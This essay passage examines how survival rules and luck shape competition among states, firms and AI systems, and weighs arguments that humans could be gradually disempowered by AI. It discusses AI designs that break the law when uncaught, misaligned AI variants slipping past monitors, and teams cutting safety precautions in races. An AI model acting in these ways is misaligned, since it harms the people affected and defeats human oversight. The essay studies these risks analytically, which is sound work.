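A wave of conquest destroys some states for reasons that have little to do with how they are run. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asks whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany invaded in the Second World War. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die. Location acts like a large amount of luck, which reduces the effect of any advantage in how a state is run.

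J. C. Sharman argues in *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015) that too few inefficient states disappear for selection to make states efficient. Very small states survive, and their number has grown. More than thirty of the 193 members of the United Nations have fewer than a million people. Tuvalu has about 10,000, and Liechtenstein, with about 40,000, has had no army since 1868. If war selected strongly for military power, such states should be rare, because the weakest would disappear first. Sharman thinks shared rules about who counts as a sovereign state better explain their survival.

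Recognition can protect larger states as well. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) presents a formal model in which a state survives even though its institutions stay weak for a long time and its economy suffers. Its leaders prefer to keep control divided among themselves, outside money makes this easier, and other countries recognise the state almost regardless of how well it works.

Replacement among real states also differs from the rule in this calculation. A conqueror usually absorbs the defeated state, so no place opens for a copy of another state. New states have mostly come from the break-up of empires and federations, which helped the United Nations grow from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Their founders often copied the institutions of existing states, but not necessarily those of the most successful ones. If some founders chose to keep decisions in human hands, new human-run states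 could appear even as others died.

### Staying a great power

Waltz responded to the low death rate of states by comparing them to firms in an industry with a few large firms, where few go bankrupt but their fortunes still rise and fall. He argued that the fittest states are likewise more likely to rise to the top and stay there, and that those states do the most to shape international politics. Rendall considers this a good reply but points out that it changes the meaning of fitness from surviving to being at the top.

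The rule for survival is close to a low threshold, which states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all pass. Great-power status depends more on how a state ranks against others. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition but still exist.

Rendall therefore measures a state's fitness by its expected influence on international relations. A state can spread its traits by founding colonies or by having other states copy it, and copying matters more. Napoleon's France used modern nationalism to conquer half of Europe. Germany then adopted nationalism and later eclipsed France. The trait spread even though it may eventually have harmed France.

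This kind of competition can also reward risk. According to Rendall, the policies of Napoleon and Bismarck did not maximise their countries' chances of survival, but each country became the leading power in Europe for a time. As with firms under a harsh rank rule, the leading states may be those that took large risks and succeeded. If AI-run states took greater risks than cautious human-run states, they could become great powers more often and also collapse more often.

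Selection within countries can counteract selection between them. Rendall argues that voters in liberal democracies value security and that elections favour politicians who share that preference. A government might gain influence abroad by delegating to AI and then lose office because voters disliked the result. This check would be much weaker in an authoritarian state.

Loss of influence can be gradual, as under the proportional rule. If the economies of AI-run states grew 2 percentage points a year faster than those of human-run states, their combined share of world output would rise from half to 99 per cent in about 230 years. It would take about 92 years with a gap of 5 points and about 46 years with a gap of 10. Every human-run state could still have its borders and its seat at the United Nations, but together they would produce only 1 per cent of world output.

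### Changing under threat

States can also change to avoid being conquered. Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. In Dafoe's account, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country lost much of its knowledge of the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded that Japan open to trade, and said he would return the next year with more ships.

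About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, in which a new government under the emperor set out to modernise the country. It sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and within decades Japan was a great power. Japan survived as a state, so it would not appear as a death in Fazal's data, but foreign pressure had changed how it was run. Its position as an island had shielded it from that pressure for some two centuries.

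Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, looked for the same effect across the world. They collected data on how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2009. Countries rarely invent such technologies, so for most of them adoption depends on whether their governments encourage or block foreign inventions. Established industries often lobby governments to block new technologies. Milner and Solstad cite earlier research that attributes half of the observed variation in the spread of technology to such lobbies.

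Their model explains when a government will resist this lobbying. Suppose that, with probability p, a country gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ. Losing the dispute costs the country 1. If one side is much stronger, the other backs down. If they are closely matched, both escalate, and each has some chance of winning. When the country adopts more technology, it becomes stronger, so a few rivals that would have forced it to back down no longer can, and a few others now back down themselves. As long as rivals exist at both of these margins, one more unit of strength reduces the expected loss by

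p/(2γ)

If the chance of a dispute is 20 per cent and γ is 1, a country that becomes 0.1 units stronger reduces its expected loss by 1 per cent of what it would lose in a defeat. If γ is 2, the reduction is half as large, because fewer rivals are close enough for the extra strength to matter. The spread of strength among states thus has the same effect as the spread of luck in Lazear and Rosen's contest.

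Milner and Solstad show that, in the model, a wider spread of strength also means more concentrated power. They measure concentration with an index that increases with the sum of states' squared shares of power. That sum is 0.1 for ten equal states, and 0.325 if two superpowers have 40 per cent each and the other eight states have 2.5 per cent each.

In the data, countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, and changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. Periods of lower concentration also had more wars, military disputes and military spending, which supports the idea that threats caused the faster adoption.

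The data include more than 90,000 yearly observations of technology use, but the concentration of world power has only one value a year, and it changes little from one year to the next. The findings therefore depend heavily on a few large changes, such as those around the world wars and the Cold War, and something else that changed at the same time could have affected adoption.

Adopting these technologies also differs from delegating decisions. A government that builds railways because it fears its neighbours still makes its own decisions. It could likewise buy AI systems for its army, tax offices and laboratories while keeping people in charge. Foreign threats would push it to delegate decisions to AI only if relying on human decision-makers put it at a serious disadvantage, for example because they reacted too slowly.

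If AI gave one or two states an enormous lead, the model suggests that other states would have less reason to try to catch up, because no realistic improvement would let them resist. The leaders might also cooperate to keep the technology to themselves. Milner and Solstad mention that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons technology during the Cold War, when power was very concentrated.

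### When only ten states compete

Chance also matters a lot among a few great powers, as it did in the market of ten firms. In 1958, the Australian statistician Patrick Moran described a simple model of chance and selection, now called the Moran process. In each step, one member of a population disappears at random and a copy of a member takes its place. Fitter members are more likely to be copied.

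Imagine ten states, five of them AI-run and 5 per cent fitter than the human-run ones. Most replacements change nothing, because an AI-run state replaces another AI-run state or a human-run state replaces another human-run one. When the mix does change, the number of AI-run states goes up 51.2 per cent of the time and down 48.8 per cent. The process continues until one type has all ten places. If r is the relative fitness of the AI-run type (here 1.05), N the number of states and k the number that are AI-run at first, the chance that the AI-run type takes over is

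(1 − r⁻ᵏ)/(1 − r⁻ᴺ)

For these ten states, this is 56 per cent. In the other 44 per cent of cases, the less fit human-run type takes over.

| Number of states | Half AI-run at first, 5% fitter | Half AI-run at first, 50% fitter | One AI-run at first, 5% fitter | One AI-run at first, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 56% | 88% | 12% | 10% |
| 50 | 77% | over 99.9% | 5.2% | 2% |
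| 200 | 99% | over 99.9% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

If half of 1,000 states are AI-run at first and have a 5 per cent advantage over the rest, they are almost certain to prevail. The world's 200 or so states would also be enough for this result, but most of them do not compete directly with each other. Paraguay's survival, for example, hardly depends on how well Nepal is run. In a contest among great powers, the relevant number is closer to ten, or even two.

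A type that starts with a single member will probably disappear, even in a large population. If one state among 1,000 is AI-run and has a 5 per cent advantage, AI-run states become a lasting majority less than one time in twenty, because chance usually eliminates the first one or its few copies before they become common. A new form of government could therefore fail several times before it spread, even if it was better from the start.

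Chance also takes a long time to make all states the same type, about 65 replacements on average when there are ten states. If one of ten great powers lost its place every 25 years, this would take about 1,600 years, and war, trade and AI would change many times before then.

States can convert before any of these replacements happen. If the ten governments watch each other and copy what seems to work, they could all delegate within a few years. But ten states are too few to provide much evidence of what works, so they may copy the AI systems of a country that succeeded because of geography, allies or luck.

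## How arguments about AI disempowerment use survival by rank

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over one role after another, even if none of those systems seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment. In an online debate about the idea, one of its defenders used a thought experiment to explain why people could not simply choose to stay in control.

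Two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for power over a week, and whichever has more at the end survives. People are in charge of both teams at the start. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same, but on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, with its people no longer in charge.

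The contest follows a rank rule in which the stronger of two teams survives and luck plays no part. The size of the advantage therefore doesn't matter, as in the market where every firm of the same type earned exactly the same. If staying in charge reduces Team B's power by even a millionth, Team B disappears.

### Adding luck to the contest

A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether Team B would lose ground only once or keep losing it. The critic then accepted a single winner for the sake of argument, but added luck to the scenario. The teams are now AI companies, and Team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. Team B's people now want as much power as possible for themselves, and they don't mind if an AI makes the decisions along the way.

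Suppose first that alignment is solved, so that an AI reliably pursues what the people it works for want. Team B's AI can then compete exactly as Team A's does and consult people only about what to do with the winnings. Human control puts Team B at almost no disadvantage, so it wins about half the time.

If alignment is still unsolved, Team B has to stop and work on it. In the critic's example this takes a month and succeeds half the time. Team B still wins the race if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. The chance that its people win and keep control is therefore

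2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

In another sixth of cases Team B wins but loses control of its AI, and in the remaining two thirds Team A wins.

These chances depend on how far apart the teams might start. If the starting gap could be as large as a year in either direction, a month's delay would leave Team B with a 46 per cent chance of winning, and a 23 per cent chance of winning with its people in control. If the gap could never exceed a month, Team B would have no chance of winning.

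An agreement that both teams stop for a month would also change the result, because neither would fall behind. If each team's work succeeds half the time, the winning team's people would then keep control in half of all cases instead of a sixth. The critic thought such an agreement was possible in principle, but only if the people in Team A also cared about keeping control.

### Costs that fade and costs that build up

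The defender did not accept that Team B would be set back only once. AI systems build successors, and checking each one takes substantial resources even if most turn out well. In the defender's example, an AI offers to build a successor that will win the contest if it is aligned, but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. A team that refuses such offers falls a little further behind each time, while a team that always accepts is more likely than not to have lost control by the seventh successor, because the chance that all seven are aligned is about 48 per cent.

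In a long contest, it makes a large difference whether a delay happens once or recurs. Suppose two teams start level, and each month luck shifts the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of two weeks. Team B loses either four weeks at the start, to solve alignment permanently, or one week every month.

| Contest decided after | Team B's chance with no cost | With four weeks lost at the start | With one week lost every month |
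|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 16 months | 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 36 months | 50% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 100 months | 50% | 42% | almost zero |

The effect of luck on the lead grows with the square root of time. A one-time loss of four weeks stays the same size, so it matters less and less, but a loss of one week a month grows in proportion to time and eventually outweighs any plausible run of luck.

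The same contrast appears if both teams survive and power shifts gradually, as under the proportional rule. If Team B loses a tenth of its power once, its share of their combined power falls from 50 to 47 per cent and stays there. If it loses 1 per cent relative to Team A every week, it still survives, but its share falls to 37 per cent after a year and to about half a per cent after ten years. The defender's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on a rank rule if human control keeps weakening a team relative to its rival and the contest is long. Under a threshold rule, neither loss would matter while Team B stayed above the standard.

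Some recurring costs matter less over time. The debate moved on to the cost of supporting people who no longer do useful work. One participant estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 per cent of world output, and another replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would cost far more.

Two hypothetical nations start with equal output, and each would grow by 10 per cent a year if it reinvested everything. If one spends 30 per cent of its output on its people every year while the other reinvests everything, it grows by only 7 per cent, and its share of their joint output falls from half to 1 per cent in about 166 years. If it instead spends a fixed sum each year, equal to 30 per cent of its initial output, that sum becomes a small part of its budget as its economy grows. Its output eventually settles at 70 per cent of its rival's, which is 41 per cent of the joint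 total.

A firm faces a similar choice. Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, and the other employs ten AI workers. If a person and an AI worker do equal amounts of work, the first company pays $1,667 for each worker's output, while the second pays $1,000. But if the person only owns or directs a company with 1,000 AI workers, the same $5,000 salary adds half a per cent to its costs.

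Human control therefore puts a firm at little disadvantage if people only set the aims and collect the profits, but at a much greater one if they must approve each decision, because the number of decisions grows with the firm. The defender argued that when AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide would destroy itself. That could well be true of a trading firm, but waiting for people to decide might not delay a bridge-building company much, since it might have to wait months for planning permission anyway.

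### Do firms compete, or AI designs?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a fuller argument. It starts with firms that use AI to write emails and ends with AI systems that make the decisions chief executives and politicians make now. At first, people check the results carefully. After months or years without making a correction, they stop checking to save money. Later they let AI systems use bank accounts and hire and fire staff.

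Hendrycks expects companies and countries that resist to "simply be outcompeted", while those that go along expand their influence. Being outcompeted could mean closing under a rank rule, falling below a threshold in a price war, or just losing market share. Expanding influence fits the proportional rule best.

The more formal part of the argument also uses growth. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, since people copy and modify the ones that work well. But the conditions hold even if one variant spreads only slightly faster than another, so they don't show how quickly it takes over. The slower variant can also keep growing in absolute numbers.

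This argument is mainly about the spread of AI designs, and a design can disappear while the company that used it survives. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. The company moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks likewise expects corporations with weaker AI designs to copy better ones.

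The paper's main conclusion, that the most successful AI systems will tend to be selfish, could therefore hold even if no firm closed. In one of its examples, an AI that must never break the law competes with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. If firms copy whichever AI earns more, the weaker constraint spreads as they switch. Better detection or larger fines could reverse this by making the lawbreaking AI less profitable.

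Hendrycks also argues that selection among AI systems could be very fast, because it depends on the number of generations, and several AI generations could pass within minutes. The survival rule affects how much this speed matters. Suppose one type of AI agent has an edge of 0.1σ over another, measured over a year, and the better half of the agents survive each round. With one round a year, the stronger type takes about 58 years to go from equal numbers to outnumbering the other 99 to 1.

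A year has 8,760 hours, so when rounds are hourly instead of yearly, the edge in each round is 8,760 times smaller. If luck is independent from hour to hour, its spread is only about 94 times smaller (the square root of 8,760), so an hour's results are a much poorer guide to quality than a year's. The shift takes about 5,400 rounds, or 225 days, which is only 94 times as fast as with yearly rounds, even though rounds are 8,760 times as frequent. Under the proportional rule in a large market, hourly rounds do not speed up the shift, because the hourly growth adds up to the same yearly total.

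Short generations do help in another way, because each one can introduce new designs, as in the markets of AI agents that Pilgrim and colleagues ran. The best type may therefore keep improving, and its advantage may grow.

### What gradual disempowerment needs

Kulveit and colleagues do not specify a survival rule. When they write that decision-makers who resist will be displaced, they could mean that a rival drives the organisation out of business, or that a board dismisses a chief executive who refuses to delegate to AI. In the second case, the company switches to delegating, though it may never have been close to failing.

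Much of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't depend on survival by rank. The paper argues that states, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people's work and thinking. If a government gets most of its revenue from AI-run firms, it has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. This could happen in every country at once, even if no country conquered another.

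Mohseni reaches a related conclusion by modelling people and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. If an AI population that doesn't care about people could produce 95 per cent as much without them, people's cooperation is worth at most 5 per cent of the resources to that population. If people need more than that to be as well off as they were before AI, they can't get it through exchange. They need an AI that cares about them or a credible way to make it worse off. This part of the model has no survival rule, because the AI acts as a single party and no competitor disappears.

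These arguments replace the survival rule with the assumption that powerful institutions treat people well because people are useful to them. Laws, elections and habits could also lead institutions to treat people well, at least for a while, but they would have to keep working after the people they protect had lost much of their economic importance.

### Races in which all the competitors survive

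The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has an explicit rank rule, but the losing teams don't have to close. Changing the prize in the model shows that teams have a reason to cut precautions because a small lead sharply changes their reward.

Suppose two teams both take full precautions, and one considers reducing its precautions from 1 to 0.9. Under the rank rule, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59.5 per cent. Its AI would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so its chance of winning safely would be nearly 54 per cent. The team would therefore gain from the cut, and the other team has the same incentive.

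Now suppose the teams divide the prize according to the size of the lead. They split it evenly if they are level, and a team with the largest possible lead gets all of it. The same cut in precautions now raises the first team's expected share only from 50 to 55 per cent. After allowing for the risk of disaster, that is worth 49.5 per cent of the prize, slightly less than the 50 per cent it expects without the cut, so both teams keep full precautions. The teams, their abilities and their uncertainty are the same in both versions, so the choice of rule alone produces the race to cut precautions.

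Competition can also lead firms to hand too much work to AI even when no firm wins or closes. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each of a fixed number of identical firms chooses once how many jobs to automate. With the figures used earlier for ten firms, automating one job saves a firm $70 but costs the industry $35 in lost sales, of which the firm bears $3.50. The firm therefore gains $66.50, while the industry as a whole gains only $35.

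If the cost of installing AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest, firms acting separately each automate 66.5 per cent of their jobs. Under a binding agreement, they would stop at 35 per cent, and each would gain $6.13 for every job it had at the start, compared with $1.16 when they act separately.

Automation can even reduce every firm's profit. If AI cost $80 per job instead of $30 and were free to install, a firm would save $20 on each job it automated and lose $3.50 of its own sales, for a net gain of $16.50. All ten firms would therefore automate every job. Each would then save $20 per job but lose $35 in sales, so its profit would be $15 per job lower than if no firm had automated.

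Each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do, so a promise to hold back is not credible. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the first example, a tax of $31.50 on each automated job would make each firm bear the whole $35 loss. Excess automation is greater in markets with more firms. A monopolist would have no reason to automate too much, because it would already bear the whole loss.

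The model shows that an incentive can be strong enough to make every firm change even if a firm that resisted would survive, though it concerns replacing workers, which is not the same as delegation.

Another part of Mohseni's model does include selection, because AI variants there grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant half the time and take 30 per cent of its resources when they do. Misaligned variants then lose 15 per cent on average, more than aligned variants give away, so the misaligned ones die out.

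If the monitors catch only one in five, the average loss is 6 per cent. Misaligned variants then spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 210 rounds. The monitors may also be AI systems from the same population, which makes detection less likely as misaligned variants become common. With the original penalties, misaligned variants would then die out if they started below a third of the population and take over if they started above it.

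A different survival rule would change these results. Under a threshold rule, aligned variants would survive if 90 per cent of their resources were enough to keep them running. Suppose instead that all variants start each round with equal resources and only the half that keep the most survive. If monitors catch one misaligned variant in five, the uncaught ones keep everything and rank above all the aligned variants. Misaligned variants then take over in about ten rounds instead of 210. Larger fines would not slow this down, since the caught variants already rank last.

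| Argument | Competitors | Survival rule | Luck | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, first version | Two teams of people and AI | Rank: the stronger survives | None | None | The team that insists on human control disappears |
| Two teams, second version | Two AI companies | Rank: the first to finish wins | A lead of up to three months | None | People keep control in a half or a sixth of cases |
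| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams building AI | Rank: the highest score wins | Unknown capability | None, one round only | Teams cut precautions |
| Hendrycks | AI designs, and the firms and countries that use them | Mostly proportional | Not specified | Copies and modified versions | Selfish designs spread |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People and AI in most social roles | Not specified | Not specified | Those who accept less human involvement | People gradually lose influence |
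| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Identical firms | None: all survive | None | Not needed | Firms automate too much |
| Mohseni | AI variants | Proportional | Whether monitors catch a variant | Growth of the variants that keep more | Misaligned variants spread if sanctions are weak |
| Gan | AI labs | None: labs compete for leadership | Set through the strength of the contest | Not needed | Labs move faster than they would under a common limit |

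The incentive to use more AI appears under several of these survival rules and also in models without a survival rule. It can disappear if a small lead brings only a small reward, as in the race with a shared prize. The claim that every human-run organisation will disappear is less robust. It holds only if survival has a sharp cut-off and depends little on luck, if human-run organisations have a lasting disadvantage that accumulates over a long time, or if a price war pushes human-run firms below the standard for survival.

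### What people might do about it

These models mostly leave out voters, trade unions and protesters. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the same omission in two scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario, many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. According to Jedlička, both scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked such opposition.

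English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent resistance to AI includes strikes by Hollywood writers and attempts to spoil the data that companies use for training. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier protesters. People also respond to what they expect, so a widespread belief that AI will take their jobs could cause political conflict before AI takes those jobs.

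Opposition to AI-run firms could change the outcome by shrinking their edge. Suppose AI-run firms have an edge of $1 million when they are rare, but boycotts and new laws reduce it by $20,000 for every percentage point of the market these firms gain. The edge reaches zero when they have half the market. Under either a rank rule or the proportional rule, the market settles at that even split, and human-run firms survive. Governments could also reserve some decisions for people or help new human-run firms start.

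Laws and wars can decide technical contests that performance had not decided. Jedlička mentions Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between rails. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. In a model of selection, such events act like luck and can make a small advantage irrelevant.

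The strength of this opposition is uncertain. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have AI-enhanced security forces that could hold off a revolution. This argument applies less well to peaceful opposition in a democracy, where a government can lose office without a revolution.

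Jedlička also objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will spread similarly everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so some countries may delegate far less to AI than others. This makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely in the short run. But selection depends on such differences, and if states survive by rank, those that restrict AI would be the first to fall. If states only need to pass a low threshold to survive, as most seem to now, they could keep their restrictions for a long time, although they might lose influence.

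### Whom AI-run firms serve

Even if every human-run firm disappeared, people could still own the firms that remained. Several critics of the gradual disempowerment argument consider this its weakest point. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Shareholders today often know little about their companies' daily operations but still receive the profits. Even if competition forced them to let an AI make every decision, it wouldn't force them to give the AI those profits.

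In the market of five firms, the owners of Dogwood and Elm could do very well after the other three closed. These critics therefore expect power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. The leaders of the largest companies and most powerful states would be few enough to negotiate with each other, and if their AI advisers were honest, they would learn that they were about to lose control in time to respond. Most other people might still lose their income and much of their political influence.

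David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered this objection in an interview with Rob Wiblin with the example of monarchs. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet many ended as figureheads with little freedom to act and a small share of the wealth. Legal ownership didn't protect them once others ran the state. Kings lost their power to people with their own aims, so the comparison is less worrying if AI is well aligned. It fits better if AI systems also have their own aims, or if the owners can no longer tell whether the systems are following their instructions.

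Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, people who don't control it will depend on how much those who do care about them. A group that controlled something the AI needs, such as chips, would have bargaining power. But if several groups could each supply the same thing, they would undercut each other until none got more than it would have had without a deal. Most people would be in that position when selling their labour.

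Owners can also lose ground to each other, because spending is a disadvantage under the proportional rule. If two firms earn the same return, the one that pays its owner less gains share. Suppose two AI-run firms both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other pays its owner 5 per cent of its capital each year and grows by 15 per cent. The second firm's share of their combined capital falls from half to 1 per cent in about 108 years.

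The slower firm's owner still gets richer every year, and if growth could continue for that long, 1 per cent of the total would be an enormous fortune. Whether a falling share harms anyone depends on what people need to buy. More computing power can make many goods cheaper but can't create much more land. Mohseni notes that AI systems could leave people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.
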